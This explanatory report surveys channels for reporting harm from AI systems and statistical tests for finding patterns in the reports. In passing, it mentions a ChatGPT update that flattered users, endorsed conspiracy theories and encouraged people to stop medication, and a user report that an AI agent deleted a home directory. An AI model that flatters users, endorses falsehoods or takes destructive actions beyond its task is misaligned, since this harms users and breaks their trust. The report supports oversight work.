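Two American government systems show what difference aggregating reports makes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints from the public about banks, lenders and other financial companies, and passes each one to the company concerned. The company must respond, so a customer who was charged a wrong fee has a good chance of at least getting an answer.

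Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing these complaints together. Academic researchers who did analyse them found several troubling trends, so the complaints contain patterns, and the focus on single cases is a design choice. The criticism may be a little too harsh, because the bureau has long said that complaints help it decide which companies to examine, but its process still prioritises answering individual complaints.

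The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which received thousands of reports of menstrual changes, has the opposite priority. The two health agencies that run it look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate them. Reporting a side effect does not get anyone a remedy.

In 2021, doctors began publishing cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had recently had a COVID-19 vaccine. The risk at first seemed to apply to vaccinated people in general, but later analysis, including of VAERS reports, showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that the agencies could have identified this group sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start.

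People harmed by an AI system need someone to review their individual cases and someone to look for patterns across cases. For example, when a lender's software refuses a loan, the applicant wants the decision reviewed, and future applicants need someone to notice that the software keeps refusing people like them. One form can start both processes, as long as the report stays available for analysis after the individual case is closed.

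### Flaw disclosure and adverse event reporting

Under the computer security custom of *flaw disclosure*, an outsider who finds a weakness tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing anything. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed extending this custom to general-purpose AI. They want a standard report form, programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw besides security bugs, and legal protection for people who test systems in good faith. They also want a way to send one report to every company it may concern, since a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

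Flaw disclosure suits people who can reproduce a fault. The nurse might do so by staging a consultation about a steroid and saving the note the scribe produces, but a loan applicant with a single refusal has nothing to reproduce. Companies also tend to handle such reports one flaw at a time. Dai and colleagues would use much of Longpre's procedure in their own channel and add analysis across reports and a commitment to act.

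*Adverse event reporting* means telling a central body about harm after a product is in use, as with VAERS. In 2025, Lindsey Gailmard and colleagues examined such systems in public health and transport to work out how one for AI should look. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made adverse event reporting one of the eight principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested. They reason that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems such a system uncovers without new powers over AI. Gailmard and Deborah Raji, one of Dai's co-authors, both helped write the California report, so the three publications are not independent endorsements.

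A drawback of relying on existing regulators is that an AI product may fall outside their remit. American manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, and patients may report them too. But software that only drafts notes usually does not count as a medical device, so the makers of the clinic's scribe would probably not have to report such harms.

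### From Twitter users to organised user audits

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that when a tall picture contained a white face and a Black face, the site's automatic preview often showed only the white one. They posted test pictures with the faces in different positions, and others repeated the tests with new faces and backgrounds. Shen and colleagues coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for such episodes. They found that someone typically notices a problem and tells others, who form theories and test them together, and that the company sometimes makes a change.

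Twitter then ran its own, larger test and found a 4 per cent difference from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8 per cent difference in favour of women. The bias was real but smaller than the most widely shared pictures had suggested. Twitter stopped cropping most pictures this way and, in 2021, invited outsiders to look for further biases in the software, in what it called an algorithmic bias bounty.

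Twitter's users could easily test their problem, because anyone could upload two faces and see the result. Later researchers built tools to help ordinary people test for harder problems. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website for auditing programs that generate pictures from written descriptions. Before building it, the researchers watched 11 people, ten of whom had never used such a program, search for harmful pictures. One participant asked for "An African man and his car", then added "in the U.S." and later "in Africa" to see what changed. People had more to say about pictures of places they had lived in or jobs they knew, but nearly all of them needed a nudge before they drew on their own lives.

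The WeAudit website shows the results of two prompts side by side and lets people see what others have found. Users explain the harm in a structured form, and other users can discuss and check the finding. Forty-five people used the site for three weeks to audit Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator. Ten industry practitioners who looked at the reports found them insightful and could imagine using WeAudit in their own work. Their interest is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a repaired fault would be.

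An earlier study suggests that interest alone may not be enough. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies that had tried involving users in auditing. Some wanted users' evidence to help argue for fairness work inside the company. But they also described worries about bad publicity, legal and privacy concerns, and profit motives that worked against protecting small groups.

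These practitioners also struggled to combine users' judgements, because a majority vote can hide the bias an audit is meant to find. When Kelly Mack and colleagues asked disabled people to review AI-generated pictures of disability, the reviewers found that the programs mostly portrayed disabled people as sad, lonely wheelchair users. Suppose 45 people audit such pictures, and five wheelchair users object and the other 40 see nothing wrong. A majority vote would discard the five users' objection, even though they are the only people in the group who know the subject from experience.

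### Workers who pool their pay data

In most user audits, a company or a research team decides what to examine and whom to ask. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined 37 projects that involved outsiders in developing or monitoring AI in *RelAItionship Building*. The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system or who produced its data, and the projects' researchers usually started the recruitment. One healthcare project left out patients because they were less directly connected to a tool meant for staff. An audit organised this way can easily miss the people a system makes decisions about.

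In a community-led audit, the affected people choose the question. Ride-hailing drivers in Colorado wanted to know how much of each passenger's fare the company keeps. If the passenger pays $30 and the driver receives $18, the company has kept 40 per cent. The share varies from trip to trip, so a single trip doesn't show how much the company usually keeps. The drivers' union worked with researchers to build FairFare, a tool that collects drivers' trip records and calculates the company's share across all of them.

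Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed data on more than 76,000 trips. Union organisers told the researchers that the results had influenced the wording and passage of a 2024 state law requiring ride-hailing companies to disclose more about fares and pay. Dai and colleagues also say that FairFare directly affected legislation. They point out that the statistics confirmed what drivers had suspected and made their experiences much harder to dismiss as one-off anomalies.

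Forty-five volunteers who joined through a union may not be typical of Colorado's drivers, so the average could be off. The records of individual trips are still much better evidence than a driver's memory. Pooled records can also reveal harms that nobody could notice alone. When the delivery company Shipt introduced a new pay formula in 2020, workers sent screenshots of their earnings to an automated text-message service. The screenshots showed that about 40 per cent of participants had suffered a pay cut. A worker with a few bad weeks could not have distinguished such a cut from ordinary variation.

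Pooling records works best when people have the same kind of record and can legally share it. It suits drivers with fare records better than nurses, who can't freely share patients' notes.

### Reading what people already post

A public platform sometimes serves as a reporting channel by accident. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of the new version endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. By 29 April, OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Dai and colleagues suspect that Twitter's likes and reposts crudely aggregated these reports by showing how many people had the same problem.

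That worked because the fault affected nearly everybody and made for funny or shocking posts, neither of which is true of a wrong dose in a patient's file. Stories about chatbot delusions appeared on Reddit at about the same time but did not have as quick an effect. Dai and colleagues suggest that this was partly because each case appears on Reddit as a personal story, though they acknowledge that the problem was also harder to fix.

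An organisation could search for such posts without waiting for them to become popular. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google researchers, tried this with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified about 575,000 posts as being about harm from AI, then sorted them into 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones that it had built from the posts.

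The expert list of AI risks that the researchers used for comparison lacked some of the categories, including grief at losing an AI companion, which had about 8,500 posts. These posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the popular model GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Expert lists mostly treat the dangers of AI agents as an extension of older privacy and security risks. Posts about agents also rose steeply in early 2026. One user reported that an agent had deleted their entire home directory while they were away from the computer.

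Rowe and colleagues report that the effects of changes to chatbots were visible in the posts within days, but they were looking back at events they already knew about. A team watching 47 categories as the posts came in would also have seen many meaningless rises, and the study does not show how often these would have caused false alarms.

The filter also probably missed a larger share of posts about AI harm than its headline accuracy suggests. Two researchers checked 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. They found that 35 of the accepted posts and one of the rejected posts were about AI harm, so the filter had caught 35 of 36, or 97 per cent. In the full collection, however, rejected posts outnumber accepted ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 of the five million rejected posts was also about AI harm, the filter missed around 100,000 and caught only about 80 per cent. The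 true share could be much higher or lower, because this estimate rests on a single missed post.

Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the public. General frustration was the most common category, at 45 per cent of posts, and it includes many routine complaints about a product. A patient who does not know that software wrote their medical note will not post about it. Searching social media can therefore give an early hint of a new kind of harm, especially to chatbot users, but it is a poor way to detect harm to people affected by a system that a bank or hospital uses.

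### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported the near miss to their employer, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew who died.

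The Federal Aviation Administration responded by setting up a national programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the same agency could fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's staff remove identifying details, then look for recurring hazards and send out alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA cannot order an airline or airport to change anything, so the system depends on the FAA and the industry to act on the alerts.

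This design would suit frontline workers who use AI, because most of the problems they catch are near misses. A hospital could promise not to use such reports against staff and let an outside body receive them. The promise would probably matter more than a better reporting form to the call centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente, who believe managers watch every minute.

However, pilots have stronger reasons to report than most workers. They are on board the aircraft, and reporting can spare them a penalty for their own mistake. A nurse who reports a vendor's error gains no such protection, so a hospital would also have to give staff time to write reports and show them what changed because of those reports.

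### Reading official records aloud

The channels above depend on somebody noticing harm or sharing their own data. India's *social audits* instead start from the official record and check it with the people it describes.

In the 1990s the Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan, a workers' and farmers' organisation in Rajasthan, obtained copies of the wage lists for local public works and read them out at village meetings. Villagers recognised the names of people who had died, moved away or never worked on the project. A 2005 Indian law guaranteed paid work to rural households and required regular social audits of the resulting projects. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, an agency separate from the officials who ran the projects trained young people to check the records door to door and present the results at a public hearing, where officials had to respond.

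The method is good at finding false records but less good at preventing them. Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen studied repeated audits in 300 village councils in Andhra Pradesh. The amount missing in each case of wage fraud fell modestly, but irregularities in materials, which are harder to detect, became more common. The state recovered only a small part of the missing money. In the road projects Olken studied in Indonesia, villagers similarly reduced missing wages but not missing gravel.

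An AI operator could easily borrow the idea. HCA Healthcare, for example, could show each unit the requests for days off behind its 98 per cent figure, and nurses could point out wrong entries and missing requests. They would be correcting the dashboard directly, without making a separate complaint. For confidential records, such as medical notes, each patient would check only their own.

### Who has to act on the reports?

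The channels vary more in who has to act than in whether anyone analyses the reports together:

| Channel | Who runs it | Who may report | Analysed together? | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated individual reporting | Developer, deployer or outsider | Everyone the system affects | Yes | Whoever runs it, by its own commitment |
| US consumer finance complaints | Government | The public | Not as the main aim | The company must answer each complaint |
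| Vaccine side effects (VAERS) | Government | Anyone | Yes | The health agencies investigate patterns |
| Flaw disclosure | Usually the developer | Mostly researchers and testers | Seldom | The developer, if it has promised to |
| User audits, such as WeAudit | Researchers or a company | Recruited users | Yes | Nobody |
| FairFare | A union and researchers | Drivers | Yes | Nobody |
| Searches of social media | Anyone with the data | Anyone who posts | Yes | Nobody |
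| Aviation near misses | NASA | People who work in aviation | Yes | Nobody, though the regulator and industry get alerts |
| India's social audits | State agencies and village assemblies | Villagers | Yes, at a hearing | Officials must answer |

Organisers and journalists can pressure a company that has no duty to act, as FairFare's drivers did, but this takes years and favours groups that are already organised. Legislators can instead create such a duty, and have begun to do so for AI.

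### Laws that make companies report

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, usually the companies that developed them. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority (the regulator that checks products on sale), and investigations and corrective measures follow. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

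It is unclear how much Article 73 requires at present. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* also postpones the section that determines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. Article 73 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, but without that section it is hard to see which companies its reporting duty binds before December 2027.

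The 2026 regulation also dropped a plan for a compulsory template showing how providers of high-risk systems should monitor them after sale. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This leaves providers more freedom to rely on their dashboards, whereas a compulsory template could have made all of them collect reports from affected people.

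American state laws focus on the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report such incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Neither law requires reports from a hospital or bank that only uses a model.

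### Laws that let affected people report

Article 85 of the AI Act is the EU's most direct channel for reports from the public. Any person or organisation with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The legal publisher Mondaq notes that complainants do not appear to need a special interest in the case or proof of damage. A patient's relative or a campaign group could therefore complain, though the article does not guarantee them a remedy.

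This right has also applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only breaches of the Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. Anyone shown in such a picture can complain, even if they have never used the system. An EU nurse who finds wrong doses in a scribe's notes has a weaker case, because the accuracy requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and a scribe may not count as high-risk when they do.

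California also lets the public report. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page of Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, links to a confidential portal for developers and members of the public. Under SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack), a report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. It must also state whether the incident was connected with the developer's internal use of a model, which an outsider will rarely know.

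Few people will ever have an incident that qualifies, because the law is about catastrophic risks, which a California Legislature analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final text also counts serious injuries, and it includes cases in which a developer loses control of a model and somebody is hurt. Three notes with the wrong steroid dose would not qualify. The emergency services office must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. Its first yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

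The AI Act and SB 53 both protect whistleblowers, but they cover different people. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to reports of breaches of the Act. This protects people who learn of a breach through their work, which can include a nurse or caseworker at an organisation that uses an AI system. SB 53 protects only those employees of a developer whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. A Californian nurse who reports a faulty AI scribe has to rely on older state laws that protect hospital staff who complain about unsafe care.

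## How can scattered reports show a pattern of harm?

Under-reporting makes the total number of reports a poor measure of harm, but the share of reports from each group can show that a system harms one group more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test that an organisation can run as reports come in.

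To use this method, the organisation must know which groups each reporter belongs to and each group's share of the *reference population*, meaning everyone exposed to the system. Nobody has to check whether the system's decisions were right.

### Comparing two shares

The system in the earlier example makes 200,000 decisions a month, and its error rate rises from 2 to 20 per cent for a group of 1,000 people. If 5 per cent of people who get a wrong decision report it, whatever their group, the operator receives about 200 reports a month before the change, including one from this group. Afterwards it receives about 209, including ten from the group.

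Nobody would notice a rise from 200 to 209 reports, since the monthly total could easily vary by more than that. But the group makes up 0.5 per cent of the population and now sends 4.8 per cent of the reports, nearly ten times its share.

The test checks whether a group's share of the reports is more than β (beta) times its share of the population, where β is a chosen factor. If β is 2, a group that makes up 0.5 per cent of the population has to send more than 1 per cent of the reports. Setting β above 1 allows for harmless differences in how readily people report.

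The groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest that a regulator could group patients by the batch of medicine they received, to find a batch that was badly made. The clinic with the AI scribe could treat notes about drugs with a changing dose as a group. If these were 1 per cent of all notes but 8 per cent of the notes that staff complained about, the scribe would probably be handling them badly.

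The comparison detects only unequal harm. If the error rate doubled for everybody, the operator would get twice as many reports, but each group's share would stay the same, so the comparison would not detect the increase.

### From a share of reports to a risk

Members of a group may send many reports because the system harms them more often or because they report more readily. Dai and colleagues separate these two explanations with a short derivation.

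In the example, the group sends ten reports per 1,000 people, which is 9.6 times the whole population's rate of about 1.045 per 1,000. Dividing the group's share of the reports by its share of the population (4.8% ÷ 0.5%) gives the same answer, because it is the same calculation in a different order.

Reports per person are harms per person multiplied by reports per harm. Therefore:

share of reports ÷ share of population = relative risk × relative reporting

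*Relative risk* is the group's rate of harm divided by the population's rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the population's number. If the left side is at least β, and relative reporting is at most some number b, then:

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

For example, suppose no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, and the test shows that a group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population. The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40 per cent more often than average.

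The operator can't learn b from the reports. This value must account for false reports as well as eagerness to report, since both raise the number of reports per harm. If b could be as high as 2, a group that just passes the test at β = 2 may have a relative risk of only 1, which means no extra harm. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding what relative risk would be unacceptable, then setting β to that risk multiplied by the largest plausible b. With an unacceptable relative risk of 1.5 and a largest plausible b of 2, the operator would set β at 3.

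### Why frequent checking needs a special test

An ordinary significance test might have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, but only if the operator checks the data once. An operator receiving reports will want to check after every one. Each check adds to the chance of a false alarm, and if the checks never stop, there will eventually be one. In 1969 Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated that a 5 per cent test gives a false alarm 14 per cent of the time with five checks of accumulating data, and 37 per cent of the time with 100.

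Researchers make this mistake too. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) mentions a psychology study whose lead author, Dana Carney, later disavowed its conclusion, partly because the team had peeked at the data along the way.

Statisticians have developed *sequential* tests, which keep the chance of a false alarm below a set limit no matter how often the operator checks the reports. The operator can therefore test throughout the year, rather than letting the system go on harming people until a single test at the end.

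### The test as a bet

Dai and colleagues tried several sequential tests and found that one based on betting gave the best balance between speed and reliability. In this test, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. Each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.99, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.99. The game is fair if the group sends exactly β times its population share, or 1 per cent of reports in the example, because the average multiplier is then 0.01 × 1.99 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.

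If the group sends less than 1 per cent, the gambler loses money on average, so a gambler who gets rich has evidence that the group sends more. In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved a limit on how often a gambler can get rich by luck. If a gambler starts with $1 and the game doesn't favour them, the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten, and the chance of ever reaching $500 is at most one in 500, however long the game lasts. If more than one in ten gamblers could reach $10 and stop, the whole group of gamblers would end with more than $1 each on average, so the game would favour them.

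Statisticians call the gambler's money an *e-value*. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that the product of independent e-values is also a valid e-value, whereas p-values from ordinary tests usually need special corrections to be combined over time.

An operator with 50 groups runs 50 such games at once and must divide the permitted risk of a false alarm, α (alpha), equally among them. If α is 0.1, each group's share is 0.1 ÷ 50, or one in 500, so the operator flags a group only when its gambler reaches $500. The chance of ever flagging even one group that stays within the limit is then at most 10 per cent.

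It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply dollars, so the test keeps a score for each group, starting at zero:

new score = old score + ln(1 + λ(x − βp))

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the group's share of the population. The size of the bet is λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. The operator flags the group when:

score ≥ ln(number of groups ÷ α)

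With 50 groups and an α of 0.1, the threshold is ln(500), or about 6.2. If the bet stays at 1, each report from the group adds 0.688 to its score, and each report from anyone else subtracts 0.01005. In the first month, ten reports from the group and 199 from others raise the score by about 4.9, which turns $1 into about $132. At that rate, the score crosses the threshold early in the second month, at about the group's 13th report, and reaches about 9.8 by the end of that month.

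Real reports don't arrive so evenly. Allowing for chance, the test would flag the group within one month about a third of the time and within two months about nine times in ten, without anyone checking any of the decisions.

Testing 5,000 groups instead of 50 raises the threshold only from 6.2 to 10.8, and the operator would typically flag the group in the third month. The operator can therefore test combinations of characteristics, such as sex, age and ethnicity together.

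A fixed bet can detect harm late if the test has been running for a long time before the harm begins. The group's score falls by about 1.3 in each month without harm, so after a year it would be nearly 16 below zero, and the operator would not flag the group until the fifth month of harm. Dai and colleagues reduce this delay by adjusting the bet after each report. The bet rises when a report comes from the group and falls when one doesn't, so it stays near zero while the group sends few reports. An operator can also restart the test whenever it updates the system, but each restart needs its own share of the permitted false alarms.

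A simpler sequential test counts the group's reports and flags the group when the count exceeds the expected number by a safety margin. Dai and colleagues tried two versions. The strict version uses a margin wide enough for the most variable data possible. This is far too wide for small groups, and the test would take about 20 months to flag the group in the example. The other version uses a narrower margin and is much faster, but its limit on false alarms is only approximate when there are few reports.

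### Young men and the COVID-19 vaccines

Dai and colleagues first tried the tests on the real VAERS reports of myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and used official vaccination figures for the reference population.

They set β at 2 because they assumed that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the population's overall reporting rate. If that is right, a group that reports at more than twice the overall rate must include some genuine cases of myocarditis.

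The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 myocarditis reports from people of all ages and both sexes. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports, although most boys that age were not yet eligible for a vaccine. At the stricter setting of β = 3, the dates moved only to 5 April and 15 May. American health officials alerted doctors to the problem in late May, so the test could have flagged the risk to young men about two months sooner.

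That estimate is probably generous, because Dai and colleagues already knew which illness to look for. In early 2021, someone would have had to pick out myocarditis from all the other reported conditions, perhaps because doctors had begun to describe cases.

The flag also could not show that the vaccine was responsible. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so they would probably have been over-represented among the reports anyway. Vaccine monitors usually handle this problem better by comparing reports of an illness with its normal rate, sometimes for each group separately. Dai and colleagues note that their algorithms could use such a baseline, but the link between β, b and relative risk would have to be derived again.

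### Simulated reports about refused mortgages

The second trial tested what happens when many reports are not about real harm. In 2021 Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner, journalists at The Markup, found that American lenders were more likely to refuse mortgages to applicants of colour than to white applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used the same public data from 2019 for three of the largest lenders and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low compared with their income. Some of these refusals may have been justified by poor credit scores, which the public data do not include.

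These applicants had no reporting channel, so Dai and colleagues simulated reports in three ways. In the most favourable version, refused applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report. In another, every refused applicant reported. In the least favourable version, applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to report, so most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm.

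The table shows the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports. "True risk" is how often the first flagged group suffered harm, compared with the average applicant.

| Who mostly reports | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
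| People with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

When reporting was less reliable, the test raised alarms sooner but tended to flag groups that were less severely harmed. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 meant the test needed 11 to 26 times as many reports, and in one of the 100 runs with the most favourable reporting, it had flagged no group after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore advise starting with a low β and repeating the test with higher ones, which is statistically valid even on the same reports.

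In the least favourable version, the betting test did better than its guarantee. Some groups sent up to 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm, so a flag at β = 1.2 guaranteed a relative risk of only 1.2 ÷ 2.7, or 0.44. The true risk in the flagged groups was much higher, probably because groups that lenders often refused despite healthy finances were also refused more often in general. An operator can't rely on this, since with the same poor reporting and a β of 1.6, the groups that the faster counting test flagged first had an average risk only 5 per cent above normal.

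### What can mislead the test

The operator may not know the reference population. A bank has a list of its applicants, but an outside charity collecting reports about the bank doesn't. If the charity thinks a group is 0.5 per cent of applicants when it is really 1 per cent, the group will seem to send twice its share of reports even if nothing is wrong. The make-up of the population can also change, as it did when younger people became eligible for COVID-19 vaccines. Dai and colleagues say standard methods can handle noisy or changing estimates, but the operator still needs the data, which public incident databases don't provide. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting it from the organisations that deploy the systems, and warns that the range of possible true risks widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

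Publicity can create a false pattern. Suppose the system treats everyone alike, but a community newsletter tells the group's 1,000 members about the complaint form. If the share of wronged members who report rises from 5 to 25 per cent, the group would send about five reports a month instead of one, and with a fixed bet the operator would flag the group in the fifth month. The complaints could all be true even though the group is no worse off than anyone else. An operator can guard against this by asking people how they heard about the form and comparing the dates of reports with those of news stories.

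Coordinated false reports are a greater danger. Dai and colleagues, who propose aggregated individual reporting, mention *review bombing*, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews. In the example, 11 fake reports in an otherwise normal first month would flag the group. Hiding real harm would be harder, because it would take nearly 500 fake reports a month in the name of other groups to stop the harmed group's score from rising. Requiring a case number with each report would prevent most outsiders from doing either. Dai and colleagues also suggest verifying a selection of reports, which would be easy for a group flagged after a dozen reports.

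Harm to very small groups takes much longer to detect. If the harmed group had 100 members instead of 1,000, it would send about one report a month, and the operator would usually need about 13 months to flag the group instead of two. An operator can merge small groups that use the system in similar ways, but this may mix harmed people with unharmed people.

### Reports in people's own words

Someone must sort reports into groups before the test can be used, but many reports are just text. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PuLSE that finds themes in text and tests whether they are becoming more common. The paper applies it to a collection of 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, dated December 2022 to November 2025.

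First, a type of neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns a set of recurring themes from the posts, and a language model describes each theme. Analysts then choose which themes to follow. For each one, a sequential test checks whether it has grown by more than a factor β compared with its own past. Another test checks whether the themes still describe new posts well. If they don't, the system raises an alert and learns a new set, so it can pick up subjects that nobody anticipated. Analysts may restart the tests when OpenAI releases a new model.

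Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, became more common soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. PuLSE could have detected this growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model more flattering. This finding comes from a retrospective analysis by researchers who already knew that the subject had become important.

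Growth in a theme is weaker evidence than over-representation of a group, because it compares the theme with its own past instead of with a reference population. People post about what seems new or upsetting, so how often they post about something may not reflect how often it happens. For example, posts about basic use of ChatGPT became less common even as it gained users, presumably because basic use no longer seemed worth posting about.

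Comparing posts with usage can help show a pattern, though only roughly. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Dai and colleagues found 1,332 posts with certain common complaints. At least 406 of them, or 30 per cent, involved emotional engagement, whereas an OpenAI study had estimated that such conversations made up about 2 per cent of ChatGPT messages. These users had a particular reason to complain, because OpenAI had removed the model they were attached to. Their roughly 15-fold higher share among the posts suggests that the change affected them strongly. It does not mean that they were 15 times as likely to suffer harm, partly because the comparison is between posts and messages, not people.

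### Estimating how readily people report

A better estimate of b would make all these tests more informative. The most developed methods for estimating it come from research on city complaint lines, where residents report problems such as fallen trees and flooded streets. If one neighbourhood sends few reports, the city needs to know whether the neighbourhood has few problems or its residents seldom report them.

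*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to estimate how quickly people report a problem. Once a first report shows that a tree has fallen, the researchers count the further reports that arrive before an inspector comes and divide by the time that passed. If 100 trees wait an average of ten days for an inspector after the first report and attract 200 further reports, people report each tree an average of 0.2 times a day. The average delay before the first report would then be about five days, even though nobody recorded when the trees fell.

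Residents take an average of 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens, according to estimates based on 223,416 requests to New York's parks department. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others, even for similar problems. Manhattan's reporting rate was about one and a half times that of a typical borough, so assuming a b of 1.25 there would have been wrong.

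The method depends on several people coming across the same problem independently. Liu and colleagues say it doesn't easily work for private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. Most wrong loan refusals are also private. The method would suit a public chatbot that gives many users the same wrong answer. To use it, an operator must keep duplicate reports and their dates, which a complaints team may be tempted to delete.

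Reports from neighbouring areas can also provide evidence of harm where people stay silent. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) studied reports of street flooding in New York after three storms. If nobody in an area reports a flood but people in all the surrounding areas do, the area probably flooded too. The paper's model uses this to estimate where floods occurred and how readily residents of each area report them. It estimated that the reporting rate for white residents was 24 per cent higher than for Black residents and 18 per cent higher than for Hispanic residents.

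Agostini and colleagues had no record of actual floods to check these estimates against, so they tested whether the model could predict later reports. It did so somewhat better than simpler methods. Accounting for demographic differences in reporting did not clearly improve the predictions, perhaps because the later reports had the same gaps. They also assumed that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen, which would be risky to assume about complaints about AI. Still, an operator could use the same reasoning. For example, if 19 of 20 clinics using the same version of an AI scribe report that it records wrong doses for prescriptions that decrease over time, the twentieth probably has the problem too.

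Independent checks are the most reliable way to correct for bias in reports. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million New York complaints of 139 types with about a million inspections covering five types. They left out inspections prompted by a complaint, since those would have shared the complaints' bias. When their model used complaints alone, its estimates of conditions had a correlation of 0.10 with later inspection results (1 would be a perfect match). Adding the inspections raised the correlation to 0.53.

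Most of that improvement probably came from the inspections themselves. Adding complaints helped mainly when inspections were scarce and the complaints were a fair guide to conditions, as they were for rats. For an AI operator, the equivalent of these inspections is reviewing a random sample of all decisions. By checking what share of the wrong decisions in that sample had been reported, the operator could estimate each group's reporting rate instead of guessing b.

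## What should an operator do when reports and dashboards disagree?

When reports describe a harm that the dashboard does not show, the operator should first ask whether the dashboard would have changed if the harm were real. If it wouldn't have, a normal dashboard is no reason to dismiss the reports. The operator should then choose a response, from checking a few cases to switching the system off, based on how likely the harm is and the downsides of each step.

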